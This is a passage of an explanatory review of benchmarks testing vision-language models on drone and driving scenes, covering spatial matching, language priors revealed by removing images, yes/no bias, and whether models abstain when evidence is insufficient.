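Higher-resolution images did not reliably improve accuracy. Doubling the width and height of the input images raised one small model's score on judging direction from the drone by five points but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's by 1.5. Changing four of the harder tasks to multiple choice also made little difference, so the answer format does not explain most of the failures.

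Newer models may be much better at matching objects between pictures. In RSLiveBench-UAV, Astra scored 97 for finding a specified vehicle in a second picture, compared with 32 for GPT-5.6 Luna, an earlier OpenAI model. Astra's score fell to 61 when it first had to work out which vehicle appeared in both pictures. The pictures come from the same photographic session and the objects are all vehicles, so the result may not apply to people or to pictures taken hours apart.

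### From the air to the ground

During a rescue, a drone operator may need to tell someone on the ground which doorway to enter. The operator sees the roof and the layout of the streets, while the person on the ground sees walls and signs. *AeroGround* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can connect the two views, using 2,250 questions about simulated scenes. The best of the 16 pretrained models, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-2.0-pro, answered 54.4% correctly, compared with 93.3% for people and 24.6% for guessing.

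The main difficulty, which the overall score doesn't show, is using evidence from one view to answer questions about the other, such as finding a car marked in the aerial picture among those visible from the street. After the correction for guessing used in the road probing study, Doubao scored 29.6% on questions of this kind and 54.7% on those that can be answered from a single view or from both together. Its uncorrected accuracy also fell from 52.4% to 42.4% when the air and ground cameras faced the scene from opposite sides instead of the same side.

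Small objects caused many of the errors, and accuracy generally rose as the target filled more pixels. But several tasks remained difficult even with large targets, and extra pixels also had a weak effect in *SpatialUAV*. A better camera would help, but the model would still have to work out how the two views fit together.

Simulated streets are tidier than real ones, so Yi and colleagues also tested nine models on 300 questions about real urban intersections. Doubao scored 45.7% on these, and 46.8% on the same mix of tasks in simulation. The nine models' scores differed by an average of 2.6 points between the two settings. This is good evidence that the simulator does not greatly distort the overall results, at least for city traffic. The evidence is weaker for forests and deserts, which appear only in the simulated set.

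### Which way is it facing?

The direction an object faces matters because it often shows where the object will go next. *Drone-PUR* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests models with human-written, four-option questions about headings, turns and relative positions in drone pictures. The best of the 22 general-purpose models scored 36.4%, while people scored 95.6%. Model size made little difference. Qwen3-VL scored 36.4% with 8 billion parameters and 36.3% with 235 billion.

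These objects are often small, and 90% of the regions marked in the dataset each fill less than 1% of the image. But 1% of a 1,920 × 1,080 image is equal to a square 144 pixels on each side, which is plenty to show which end of a car is the front. Low resolution therefore may not cause every error.

RSLiveBench-UAV tests whether models can give a vehicle's heading as an angle. Random guessing would score about 6 out of 100. Of the 30 models tested, 27 scored 15 or less, and several did worse than guessing. The other three were GPT-5.6 Luna at 34, Astra at 77 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 79. The newest frontier models therefore seem able to judge heading far better than almost all the others, and Wu and colleagues did not test them. Their result is still a reason for caution about the small models that a drone could carry.

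### Choosing a place to land

A landing decision combines many of these skills, because the model has to find open ground, estimate its size and notice hazards. *Is your VLM Sky-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes landing safety among the 13 tasks of its benchmark, SpatialSky-Bench. The model has to assess whether a site is suitable, and GPT-4o marks the answer against a reference assessment. GPT-5 scored 50.5 out of 100, and the best model, Sky-VLM, which the researchers trained, scored 61.4.

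This score is GPT-4o's combined mark for factual correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning, not the percentage of safe decisions. A VLM wrote the reference assessments from information about the objects, open areas and hazards in each picture. A model could describe the grass and nearby trees well, miss a cable across the site and still get a middling mark. The test involved no actual landings, and the score doesn't separate calling a dangerous site safe, which could destroy the drone, from rejecting a good one, which wastes time.

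Another task in the benchmark asks models to point to free space in the picture. GPT-5 scored 5 on this, so its written assessment of a site may be little help in choosing the exact spot. The low score may be partly due to how the test reads coordinates. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 1.3 for drawing boxes in SpatialSky-Bench, but 74 on one of the box-drawing tasks in RSLiveBench-UAV, where the scoring program converts between coordinate systems for models that need it. The objects and questions differ too, but the gap is large enough to doubt that the near-zero scores reflect only the models' ability to locate things.

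### What the rankings do and don't show

All 18 embodied models in RSLiveBench-UAV scored higher overall than the three remote-sensing models, even though the remote-sensing models had trained on pictures from above. Three models are too small a sample to show that such training is useless, and the scoring program gives zero to any answer in the wrong format. GeoLLaVA-8K, a remote-sensing model, scored zero on 14 of the 17 tasks, including choosing a weather category, where even guessing should earn something. It probably failed to follow the instructions. The ranking therefore shows that the remote-sensing models are hard to use for such questions, but it doesn't measure how much they can perceive.

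Training a model for robots doesn't guarantee better results either. Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, beat 17 of the 18 embodied models, which are trained for robots. The exception, ACE-Brain, scored almost the same as Qwen on the three-dimensional tasks and 40 points higher on matching views. It seems to have learned to match views very well, but its scores for vehicle heading and the camera's position were low.

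The frontier models led that test by a wide margin, but all of them came from OpenAI. The order changes in other tests. GPT-5.4 came first in *SpatialUAV* but fourth among the general-purpose models in both *AeroGround* and *Drone-PUR*. A designer choosing a model for a drone would learn more from the model's score on the relevant task than from any overall ranking.

Training on drone pictures, like training on driving data, helps most when the test resembles the training. Sky-VLM's base model scored 17 on SpatialSky-Bench, and its score rose to 53 after training on a million examples from the same image collection. The researchers removed the test images from the training data, but they don't describe removing other pictures of the same places. Wu and colleagues made sure that no video supplied frames to both the training and test sets, and their training raised a model's overall accuracy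 by 17.5 points. Yi and colleagues used different scenes for training and testing, and their larger model gained only 2.2 points. They also trained on fewer than 10,000 examples, so the change of scenes can't fully explain the small gain.

Speed also limits the choice of model. On a data-centre processor, ACE-Brain took about eight seconds per question. A drone flying at 10 metres per second would cover about 80 metres in that time. RoboBrain2.5, another embodied model, took about 0.7 seconds but scored 33 overall, compared with 43 for ACE-Brain.

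## Do their answers come from the image?

People can often guess the answer to a driving question without seeing the road. Almost anyone would say that a driver should slow down in heavy rain, and a model whose training text contains a great deal of driving advice will give the same answer. Researchers use the term *language prior* for the answers a model favors because of its training text and the question's wording, before it processes the image.

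A prior is often useful, and human drivers rely on theirs when they can't see well. It becomes dangerous when it overrides the image, for example when a model labels an occupied crossing empty because most crossings are empty. An ordinary accuracy score doesn't reveal this, because a correct answer counts the same whether it comes from the prior or the image. The simplest check is to ask the same questions without the image.

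### Taking the image away

Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, made this check with DriveBench, a benchmark of 19,200 images and 20,498 question-answer pairs. They tested 12 models in 17 settings: one with clean images, 15 with simulated damage such as fog, motion blur or a failed camera, and one with completely black images.

Some of the questions ask what a particular road user is doing, such as going ahead or turning, and offer three possible answers. Random guessing would score about 33%.

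| | Clean image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Four of the seven models did about as well with a black image as with a clean one. The questions gave clues by naming the camera and the object's position in the picture. An object near the middle of the front camera's view is probably a vehicle travelling the same way, so "going ahead" is a good guess. LLaVA-1.5 gave that answer under every kind of image damage, which would explain why its score didn't change.

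GPT-4o's steady score is harder to interpret. Equal averages don't prove that it ignored the images it had, because it may have answered some questions correctly from the picture and different ones correctly from the text. But they do show that a score of 59% on these questions isn't evidence that a model used the images.

The other three models lost between 20 and 37 points, and two of them fell well below chance. A model could score that low by declining to choose, which would be the right response to a black image. Some newer models decline when the test allows it. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Gemma-4-12B nearly always declined when it had no images.

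The problem can be even harder to detect in written answers. GPT-3.5 scored GPT-4o's planning advice at 75.8 out of 100 when GPT-4o was given clean images and 73.2 when it was given black ones. Advice such as "keep a safe distance" suits almost any road, so a grader that checks for sensible driving will accept it. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* makes a related argument that scoring an answer by comparing its wording with a reference rewards a model for matching the phrasing of its training data.

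People became much less accurate when the picture was damaged, while most of the models hardly changed. A model that barely uses the image would also change little when the image gets worse, so this steadiness doesn't necessarily mean the models are robust.

### Some tests are much easier to guess than others

Xie and colleagues drew on an earlier dataset, DriveLM, to build DriveBench. They found that "going straight" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about what the car itself would do next. A program that always gave that answer would beat most models. They rebalanced the answers for DriveBench, but many other driving tests have the same problem because cars in ordinary traffic mostly go straight.

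Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, measured how far four benchmarks of traffic-accident videos suffer from it. They used two quantities:

Blind Gap = accuracy without video − accuracy from random guessing

Visual Gain = accuracy with video − accuracy without video

A good test of vision has a Blind Gap near zero and a large Visual Gain. On MM-AU, a benchmark with five options per question, four open models averaged 53.3% without the video and 48.6% with it. The Blind Gap was 33 points and the Visual Gain was −4.6, so the video made the models slightly worse. Giving one model more frames lowered its accuracy further.

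Repetition in the answers explains part of this. The same answer was correct for 234 of the about 2,450 questions in MM-AU, and a model can learn to favour that kind of sentence without any video. On another benchmark, TrafficQA, the same four models scored 30.9% without video and 42.7% with it, while guessing would score 25%, so they clearly got some information from the video there. Whether a model uses the image therefore depends partly on the questions.

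Korkut and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. They gave each question a shortcut score, which rises when text-only models answer it correctly and confidently, and falls when the video makes the right answer more probable. They then removed the questions with high scores, which left 836 in MM-AU. On these, a model that had played no part in the selection scored 37.8% with video, down from 45.5%, but its Visual Gain rose from about zero to 7.4 points, so the lower score was a better measure of how well it used the video.

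Other driving benchmarks fall between these extremes. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) contains questions whose answers depend on local traffic rules, such as whether a driver may turn right at a red light. The model has to work out the country from signs and number plates. Without the image, three of the stronger models lost 11 to 17 points, while the score of the older LLaVA-1.6-7B barely changed.

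Training can make the problem worse. Developers increasingly use language models to write driving questions because people are slower and more expensive. In these questions, the correct option often differs from the wrong ones in style or length. At the robotaxi company Zoox, Kulgod, Ye and colleagues trained a model on such questions (*Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Without any images, it scored 66.9% above random guessing. After they removed the clues from the wording and changed the order of training, the figure fell to 2.9%. A carmaker that looked only at the first model's accuracy could have wrongly concluded that the model had learned to interpret images.

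### Two models with the same score and different errors

Removing the image shows whether a test needs vision, but not what a model does when it has one. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) looks more closely at six small open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The study, published in November, uses 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no question-answer pairs. That is about 50 pairs per image, so they cover far fewer road scenes than the total suggests.

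The study has two parts, one on bad weather and one on junctions. A program worked out the correct answers from the labels of two existing datasets, BDD100K and DriveLM. A "wrong" answer to a question such as whether to slow down is therefore one that disagrees with the program's rule.

The affirmation gap is a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes, minus its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no. A model that always answered yes would have a gap of +100 points. The weather results were:

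| | Overall accuracy | Correct answer is yes | Correct answer is no | Affirmation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | −6.2 |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | +18.4 |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | −42.0 |
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | +29.5 |

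InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL are almost equally accurate, but they make wrong yes and wrong no answers in different proportions. Judging from the figures, the correct answer was yes for about 46% of the questions. At that rate, InternVL3 would get 241 of 1,000 questions wrong and Qwen2.5-VL would get 238 wrong. Of the 460 questions whose answer is yes, InternVL3 would wrongly answer no to 65 and Qwen2.5-VL to 125. Of the 540 whose answer is no, InternVL3 would wrongly answer yes to 176 and Qwen2.5-VL to 113.

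In a car, the consequences of those errors depend on the question, so an engineer can't choose between InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL from their overall scores. If the question is "Is there a hazard ahead?", InternVL3 would raise many false alarms but miss few hazards, while Qwen2.5-VL would miss almost twice as many. If the question is "Is it safe to overtake?", InternVL3 would be the more dangerous model because it tends to answer yes.

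However, the gap exaggerates Qwen2.5-VL's bias. In this example, Qwen2.5-VL answers yes 448 times, close to the correct 460, while InternVL3 answers yes 571 times and SmolVLM only about 280 times. A gap also doesn't prove that a model has ignored the picture, because a model that uses the picture but answers yes on very little evidence would have a gap too.

A model's bias also varies with the question. At junctions, InternVL3's gap was −2.5 points and SmolVLM's was −3.2, while Moondream's grew to +39.5. Correcting a model's bias with one adjustment for all questions would probably fail.

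Moondream shows the clearest sign of relying on a prior. Its accuracy was 80.2% on night scenes but 36.6% on clear ones, worse than a coin toss. It tended to recommend precautions even when the weather didn't warrant them.

All six models did better at night than in clear weather. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models exploit the fact that precautions such as headlights are usually right at night. That explanation doesn't fit SmolVLM well, because it rarely answers yes but still scored 79.6% at night, compared with 69.4% in clear weather. The models may do better at night simply because darkness is easy to recognise.

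Gangisetty and colleagues removed the images and found that the models often gave confident driving recommendations and only sometimes refused to answer. They describe the scores without images as strong but give no percentages in the main text, so DriveBench remains the better source for the size of the effect. They also asked some of the models to explain their answers. Correct explanations referred to things visible in the scene, while incorrect ones relied on general safety advice or invented details such as a wet road.

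### Changing the weather in the picture

If an answer depends on the image, a relevant change to the image should sometimes change the answer. Gangisetty and colleagues added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes and asked the same questions about both versions. Their measure, scene-change sensitivity, is the percentage of image pairs on which the model's answer changes.

On average, the six models changed their answers on 29.2% of the pairs, ranging from 13.4% for Moondream to 39.3% for PaliGemma. The researchers treat a higher figure as better, and Moondream's low figure fits the rest of the evidence. For the other models, the ranking is less informative than it seems, because a model that answered by tossing a coin would change its answer on half the pairs and score higher than all six.

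The ideal figure depends on how many of the correct answers should change. For example, fog affects whether to use fog lights but not whether the road has two lanes. PaliGemma was the most sensitive model but one of the less accurate, so some of its changes were probably mistakes. A better measure would be the percentage of pairs for which both of the model's answers are correct.

The altered weather is also synthetic. Artificial snow may lack signs of real snow, such as slush or tyre tracks, so a model might reasonably give it less weight. Real bad weather also removes detail from the image, which is a separate problem.

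### Rewording the question

A model that understands a question should give the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. On the weather task, the six models did so 78.5% to 87.1% of the time. On the questions drawn from DriveLM, they did so only 55.3% to 61.1% of the time. For comparison, two unrelated yes-or-no answers would agree about half the time.

Negating a question, such as changing "Should the driver stop?" to "Should the driver not stop?", changes the correct answer. On the weather task, Moondream answered 36.6% of the negated questions correctly, SmolVLM 43.2%, LLaVA-OneVision 44.2%, PaliGemma 48.6%, InternVL3 52.2% and Qwen2.5-VL 73.4%.

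Scores near 50% could come from guessing or from ignoring the word "not". A model that always ignored the word would get the negated question right exactly when it got the original wrong. Moondream would then score about 40%, close to its actual result. LLaVA-OneVision would score about 22%, so its actual score of 44.2% suggests that it sometimes responds to the word. Qwen2.5-VL seems to do so nearly always, at least on this task. On the DriveLM questions, its score fell to 56.8%, which was still the best of the six.

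These are failures of language, so they are weak evidence about whether a model used the image. A system's designer can avoid them by never asking the model a negative question, but has less control over passengers, some of whom will say "don't turn here".

### Describing the scene and deciding what to do

Gangisetty and colleagues also compared spatial questions, about where things are, with planning questions, about what to do. On DriveLM, Qwen2.5-VL scored 75.4% on spatial questions and 60.2% on planning, while InternVL3 scored 69.6% and 62.3%. PaliGemma's gap was 2.5 points, and Moondream did slightly better on planning (51.1%) than on spatial questions (48.2%).

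The junction questions from BDD100K show a similar pattern. PaliGemma scored 78.3% on perception, which includes recognising traffic lights and pedestrians, but only 38.1% on hazards. Random answers to yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so the hazard result suggests a systematic error. InternVL3 scored 86.7% on perception and 80.9% on hazards, so even a small model can do reasonably well at both. The researchers conclude that the main weakness is in turning what a model recognises into a safe decision.

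However, the spatial scores are less reassuring than they look. Across the DriveLM questions, the reported accuracies imply that only about a quarter of the correct answers were "yes". A program that always answered "no" would therefore score about 75%, and only Qwen2.5-VL scored higher, at 78.8%. The imbalance seems even stronger in the prediction questions, where Qwen2.5-VL and SmolVLM, which tend to answer "no", scored 87.5% and 85.8%, while Moondream, which tends to answer "yes", scored 16.6%. Those scores may mostly measure how often each model answers "no".

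Frontier models show the opposite pattern in *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (2026). GPT-5.5 averaged 68.9% on questions about motion and scored 94.0% on planning, while people scored 86.7% and 95.9%. The older GPT-4o scored only 54.1% on motion but 97.0% on planning. Planning normally requires knowing how the traffic is moving. If a model can choose the right plan without knowing that, general driving sense is probably enough to pick out the right option.

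### Larger, newer and driving-trained models

The November study tested six small general-purpose models, none of them a frontier model or trained for driving, so its figures for bias, altered weather and negation apply only to models of that kind. Tests without images cover a wider range of models.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six general and medical benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images. Larger models know more, so they may be better at guessing.

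Part of that figure is luck. A model that scores 80% on four-option questions would still get 25%, almost a third of its score, by guessing at random. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, questions without the images and flagged those that at least one model answered correctly. It flagged 86.2% of the yes-or-no questions, but if all five models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on about 96.9% of them (1 − 0.5⁵), so the 86.2% is no evidence of a language prior. It flagged 17.5% of the open-ended questions, for which a lucky guess is unlikely.

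Newer open models depend heavily on the image for some tasks and hardly at all for others. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), three models, including Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, lost up to 60 points on some tasks without images, but their scores on others barely changed. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the image.

A model can also take in the right information from an image but fail to use it in its answer, a problem that a better camera wouldn't fix. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used pictures of familiar things altered to have an unusual number of parts. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrongly gave the familiar number, a probe found the true number in its middle layers in 62.5% of cases, but the familiar number became dominant in later layers. This resembles the truck-indicator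 failures in the probing study of small driving models, where the information reached the last layer but not the answer.

Training a model for driving doesn't reliably make it use the image. In DriveBench, the specialist model Dolphins scored 52.9 on planning with clean images and 61.0 with black ones. With black images, DriveLM's own model dropped from 68.7 to 65.2 on planning, but from 44.3 to 4.7 on predicting what other road users would do, so it did depend on the image for prediction.

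Driving models also receive information in text, such as the car's recent motion and the route. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing this text greatly lowered the planning scores of models trained for driving, while removing their written reasoning made little difference. The car's speed is useful because on an open road it largely determines where the car will be in a few seconds. A model can therefore match a human driver's recorded path quite well while using little information from the cameras.

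Success at steering around cones is stronger evidence that a model uses the image. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four frontier models by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla around a car park at low speed. The models received camera frames and issued commands for steering and speed. GPT-6 Astra completed the course on its second attempt. No other attempt, by Astra or by Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol or Grok 4.6, got past the halfway point. One completed course is a small sample, but it is hard to see how Astra could have managed it from the wording of its instructions alone.

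## Do they know when they have not seen enough?

Suppose a photograph shows the front half of a car sticking out from behind a parked lorry, and someone asks a model whether the car is moving. The model correctly answers yes, but the photograph does not justify the answer, because a car stopped in the same place could look identical.

Guesses like this can score well on a test where most cars are moving, but they fail on a street where most are parked. Removing the images reveals whether a model uses them, but it doesn't catch a model that finds the right car and then gives an answer the picture doesn't support. In such cases, the model should abstain, or decline to answer because the evidence is insufficient.

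### Answering only above a threshold

The usual way to make a system abstain is selective prediction. The system attaches a confidence to each answer and withholds any answer below a chosen threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (Ortiz, 2026) measured both for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, on 300 five-option questions about video clips unrelated to driving.

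| Confidence threshold | Coverage | Risk | Questions answered | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 296 | 70 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 191 | 18 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 52 | 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.71 removed 52 wrong answers, but it also removed 53 correct ones.

The best threshold depends on what each outcome costs, a result that Ortiz credits to Chow (1970). If a correct answer costs nothing and the model has a probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p) × the cost of an error on average. Answering is worthwhile when that is less than the cost of declining, so the rule is:

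answer if p > 1 − (cost of declining / cost of an error)

If an error is ten times as bad as declining to answer, the system should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. This works only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

*Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) describes a way to set the threshold from data. Engineers take cases with known answers and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the error rate, plus a margin for chance, below a set limit. The guarantee holds only if later cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and they may not once a drone flies over different terrain.

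Confidence should also fall when the model sees less. When Ortiz cut the video from as many as 18 frames to six, the median confidence stayed at 0.9. The error rate without a threshold rose by only about four points, and above the 0.71 threshold it stayed at about 9%, so most of that confidence was still justified. Ortiz, however, takes the unchanged median as a sign that the model can't detect when it lacks evidence.

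The evidence of overconfidence was clearer when the model saw only the first half of each clip. Its accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, but the average probability it gave its chosen option fell only from 87.1% to 86.1%, so the gap between the two grew from about five percentage points to nine.

A confidence score also doesn't show what an answer is based on. In *SIEVES* (2026), the model has to crop the image to the part that supports its answer. A separate program then estimates whether the answer is correct, whether the crop shows the right place and whether the crop supports the answer. At the same permitted error rate, this method answered up to six times as many questions as methods that didn't use crops. But even a perfect crop of the half-hidden car may contain no evidence that it is moving.

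### The same question with and without the evidence

In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das test whether models abstain when they lack the evidence to answer a question. Their benchmark, DriveAnswer, has 20,151 questions about 802 nuScenes scenes. The model gets each question twice, once with enough evidence to answer it and once with key views or moments removed. It passes the pair only if it answers correctly when the evidence is sufficient and abstains when it is not.

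One question is whether a pedestrian is stationary or moving. The full version includes pictures of her from several moments, so the model can compare her positions. The reduced version still shows her but omits the pictures needed to tell whether she moved. If she is walking, a model passes the pair only if it answers "moving" to the full version and abstains on the reduced one. It fails if it answers "moving" both times, even though that is true, or if it abstains both times.

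Checking whether the pedestrian is visible is therefore not enough. In about 60% of the reduced versions, every object in the question is still visible. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a rule that abstained whenever an object was missing, and otherwise always gave the correct answer, would pass 37% of the pairs, or 44% with a stricter definition of visibility.

A reviewer checked 120 of the questions and agreed that the full evidence was enough in 117 cases and that the reduced evidence was not enough in 117. What counts as enough is still partly a judgement. For example, a pedestrian photographed in mid-stride is probably walking, but DriveAnswer requires pictures from more than one moment before a model may give that answer.

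### How often models answered anyway

The main test used 2,830 questions from 38 scenes. None of the five models had trained on the benchmark. For the strictest score, a model also had to draw a box around every object the answer depended on.

| | Correct with full evidence | Pairs passed | Pairs passed with all evidence marked | Answered with insufficient evidence | Declined with full evidence |
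|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.31% | 44.35% | 21.55% | 30.42% | 6.54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.81% | 17.42% | 7.49% | 50.74% | 11.77% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 55.44% | 13.71% | 0.04% | 55.94% | 13.18% |
| Molmo2-ER | 53.64% | 14.13% | 0.00% | 58.98% | 17.39% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 39.47% | 8.62% | 0.00% | 70.64% | 6.64% |

Gemma, the best of the five models, passed fewer than half the pairs. The near-zero scores for marking evidence are less informative, because the three models that got them may have had trouble with the required box format. They could usually tell whether an object was present but almost never drew an acceptable box. Nguyen and colleagues also asked for the boxes separately from the answers, so a correct box doesn't prove that the model based its answer on that part of the picture.

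Qwen's results on motion questions show how misleading accuracy can be. The model answered 83.23% of them correctly with full evidence but passed only 1.08% of the pairs, because it also answered 98.29% of the versions with reduced evidence. Any answer to a reduced version counts as a failure, even a correct one, so the pair score doesn't measure how accurate those guesses were.

Qwen did almost the reverse on questions about where one object is relative to another. It abstained on 92.17% of the reduced versions but answered only 31.22% of the full ones correctly. If its results on the two halves of a pair were independent, its overall scores imply that it would pass about 27% of pairs (0.5481 × 0.4926). It passed only 17.42%, because it tended to answer one type of question and decline another regardless of the evidence. A single confidence threshold for all questions would probably not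 correct this.

### Do larger models abstain more?

DriveAnswer covers only small open models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on exam and document questions, about half of them made unanswerable, for example by hiding part of a picture. GPT-5 abstained on 4.9% of the unanswerable science questions and Claude on 1.2%. When the prompt warned of consequences for wrong answers, these rates rose to 37.2% and 41.7%.

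Having a second AI agent check each answer raised Claude's figure to 82.9% even without the warning. But Claude then got only 38.2% of the answerable questions right, down from 60.7%. Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models need to be trained to abstain, not just given better prompts or more agents.

Frontier models also differ widely in how often they abstain. In *VB* (2026), a test of whether models can tell what is visible in an image, GPT-5 abstained on 78 of 300 items and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14. Gemini had the higher overall score, so abstaining more often doesn't by itself mean a model judges evidence better. These results don't cover the newest frontier models or driving scenes.

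### Learning to judge evidence, or learning the test?

Nguyen and colleagues then trained Gemma and Qwen on pairs from other scenes. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. For each pair, the loss was:

½ × (loss for the correct answer with full evidence + loss for "abstain" with reduced evidence)

This raised Gemma's share of pairs passed from 44.35% to 81.20%, and Qwen's from 17.42% to 82.86%. Adding practice in marking the evidence hardly changed those scores, but it raised the share of pairs that Gemma passed with all the evidence marked from 42.79% to 62.37%. Adding a further term that directly compared the two versions of each question brought Gemma to 82.44% and 63.29%, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

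The gain is large, but the models may have learned to recognise how the researchers removed the evidence. After the final stage of training, Gemma abstained on every motion question with evidence removed and needlessly declined only 0.18% of those with full evidence. Each picture comes with a label giving its camera and time, so a model could do equally well without looking at the pedestrian, by counting the moments shown and abstaining when there were too few.

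Another group of questions, which looks even easier to pass this way, asks whether a second camera or a picture from a nearby moment makes it possible to identify a car that the main picture doesn't show clearly. With full evidence, the five untrained models always either answered correctly or abstained. There was apparently only one answer to give, so a model could pass by checking whether the extra picture was there. Trained Gemma passed 100% of these pairs.

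After training, Gemma was also much better at declining to answer than at answering correctly. It abstained on all the reduced questions about how the relation between two objects changed over time, but got only 57.76% of the full versions right. On questions about an object's place on the map, such as its relation to a walkway, it abstained on 98.38% of the reduced versions but got only 49.19% of the full ones right, fewer than before training. Gemma often misread the evidence but almost always abstained when it was missing, so it may be relying on a simpler sign that something has been removed.

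The questions about relative position are better evidence of real learning. In one example, the reduced version doesn't show the minivan that the question is about, so the model has to search the picture to find that the minivan is missing. Gemma's pass rate on these questions rose from 51.27% to 92.05%. But Gemma may have learned only to check whether an object is visible.

Nguyen and colleagues checked for shortcuts by testing untrained Gemma without images. It still had the wording of the questions and the camera and time labels, but it nearly always declined to answer and got only 3.31% of the full-evidence questions right. The text therefore doesn't reveal the answers to a model new to the benchmark. But the check doesn't show what a model could learn during training from the number of pictures. Researchers could test this by giving trained Gemma the usual number of pictures and time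 labels, but making all the pictures copies of one moment. If it still abstained on the motion questions, it would have to be comparing the pictures and not just counting them.

Experiments outside driving give good reason to suspect a shortcut. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions paired with the correct image and decline those paired with a blank one. The model stopped answering questions about blank images altogether. But when given the wrong image, such as a different patient's scan, it still answered as if the image were the right one about 92% of the time.

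Training on blank and wrong images together reduced unsupported answers to 6.1% across all the unsuitable images. It also made the model decline 22.2% of questions that came with the correct image, up from 1.6%. In a related experiment, the improvement carried over to subjects left out of training. The skill therefore seems to transfer more easily to new subjects than to new ways of losing evidence. In driving, evidence can be lost in many ways, such as through a passing bus, a dirty lens or a dropped video frame.

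### What abstaining means in motion

DriveAnswer also has questions about whether the car should proceed, slow or stop. When the evidence was insufficient, four of the five untrained models still answered all of these questions, and the fifth answered 97.52%. After a separate training run that included such questions, Gemma and Qwen abstained on 98% to 100% of the versions with insufficient evidence. With full evidence, they chose the correct action 63% to 76% of the time. Always answering "slow" would have scored 77%, so there is little sign that they had learned to choose the right action.

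The scoring also counts "slow" as a failure when the evidence is insufficient, even though a careful driver might slow down in that situation. A car keeps moving after the model abstains, and at 50 kilometres an hour it covers about 14 metres in the next second. Designers therefore have to decide what the vehicle does after each abstention, including which fallback manoeuvre it uses if the model never answers.

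If the VLM only advises a separate planner, the system can carry on without its advice, but a VLM that drives the car directly has no planner to fall back on. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) describes a small language model that predicts other road users' intentions and sends corrections to the planner. When a prediction is uncertain, the system treats it as an abstention rather than a conflict between the vehicles. This avoids braking for every ambiguous movement, but it is safe only if the planner can detect a real conflict in some other way.

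After its final stage of training, Gemma declined to answer 2.44% of the questions for which it had enough evidence. At one question a second, that would be about 88 needless abstentions an hour. They would probably come in clusters, because consecutive pictures are similar. If each one made the car brake, the braking could cause a rear-end collision, and drivers might soon switch the system off. A drone that can hover has more time to wait, but waiting uses up its battery.

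A cautious guess is sometimes more useful than no answer. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) separates video questions into ones a model can answer, ones it can only guess from clues, and ones it can't answer. After ordinary refusal training, a 2-billion-parameter model declined 84.6% of the questions it could have guessed. When the training also taught it to give answers marked as guesses, it declined 47.1% of those questions and still declined more than 92% of the unanswerable ones. For the half-hidden car, an answer of "probably moving" would let a planner leave extra room without treating the guess as a fact.

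The vehicle can often get the missing evidence, too. Another picture half a second later may show whether the pedestrian is moving, though a car at 50 kilometres an hour will have travelled seven metres by then. If a lorry hides her, waiting may not help, and the car may have to slow down until its camera has a clear view past the lorry. The risk of declining to answer therefore changes from moment to moment. It is low for a drone hovering in open air and high for a car in fast traffic, so a fixed confidence threshold can't be right for both.

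## What happens when the view is degraded, unfamiliar or misleading?

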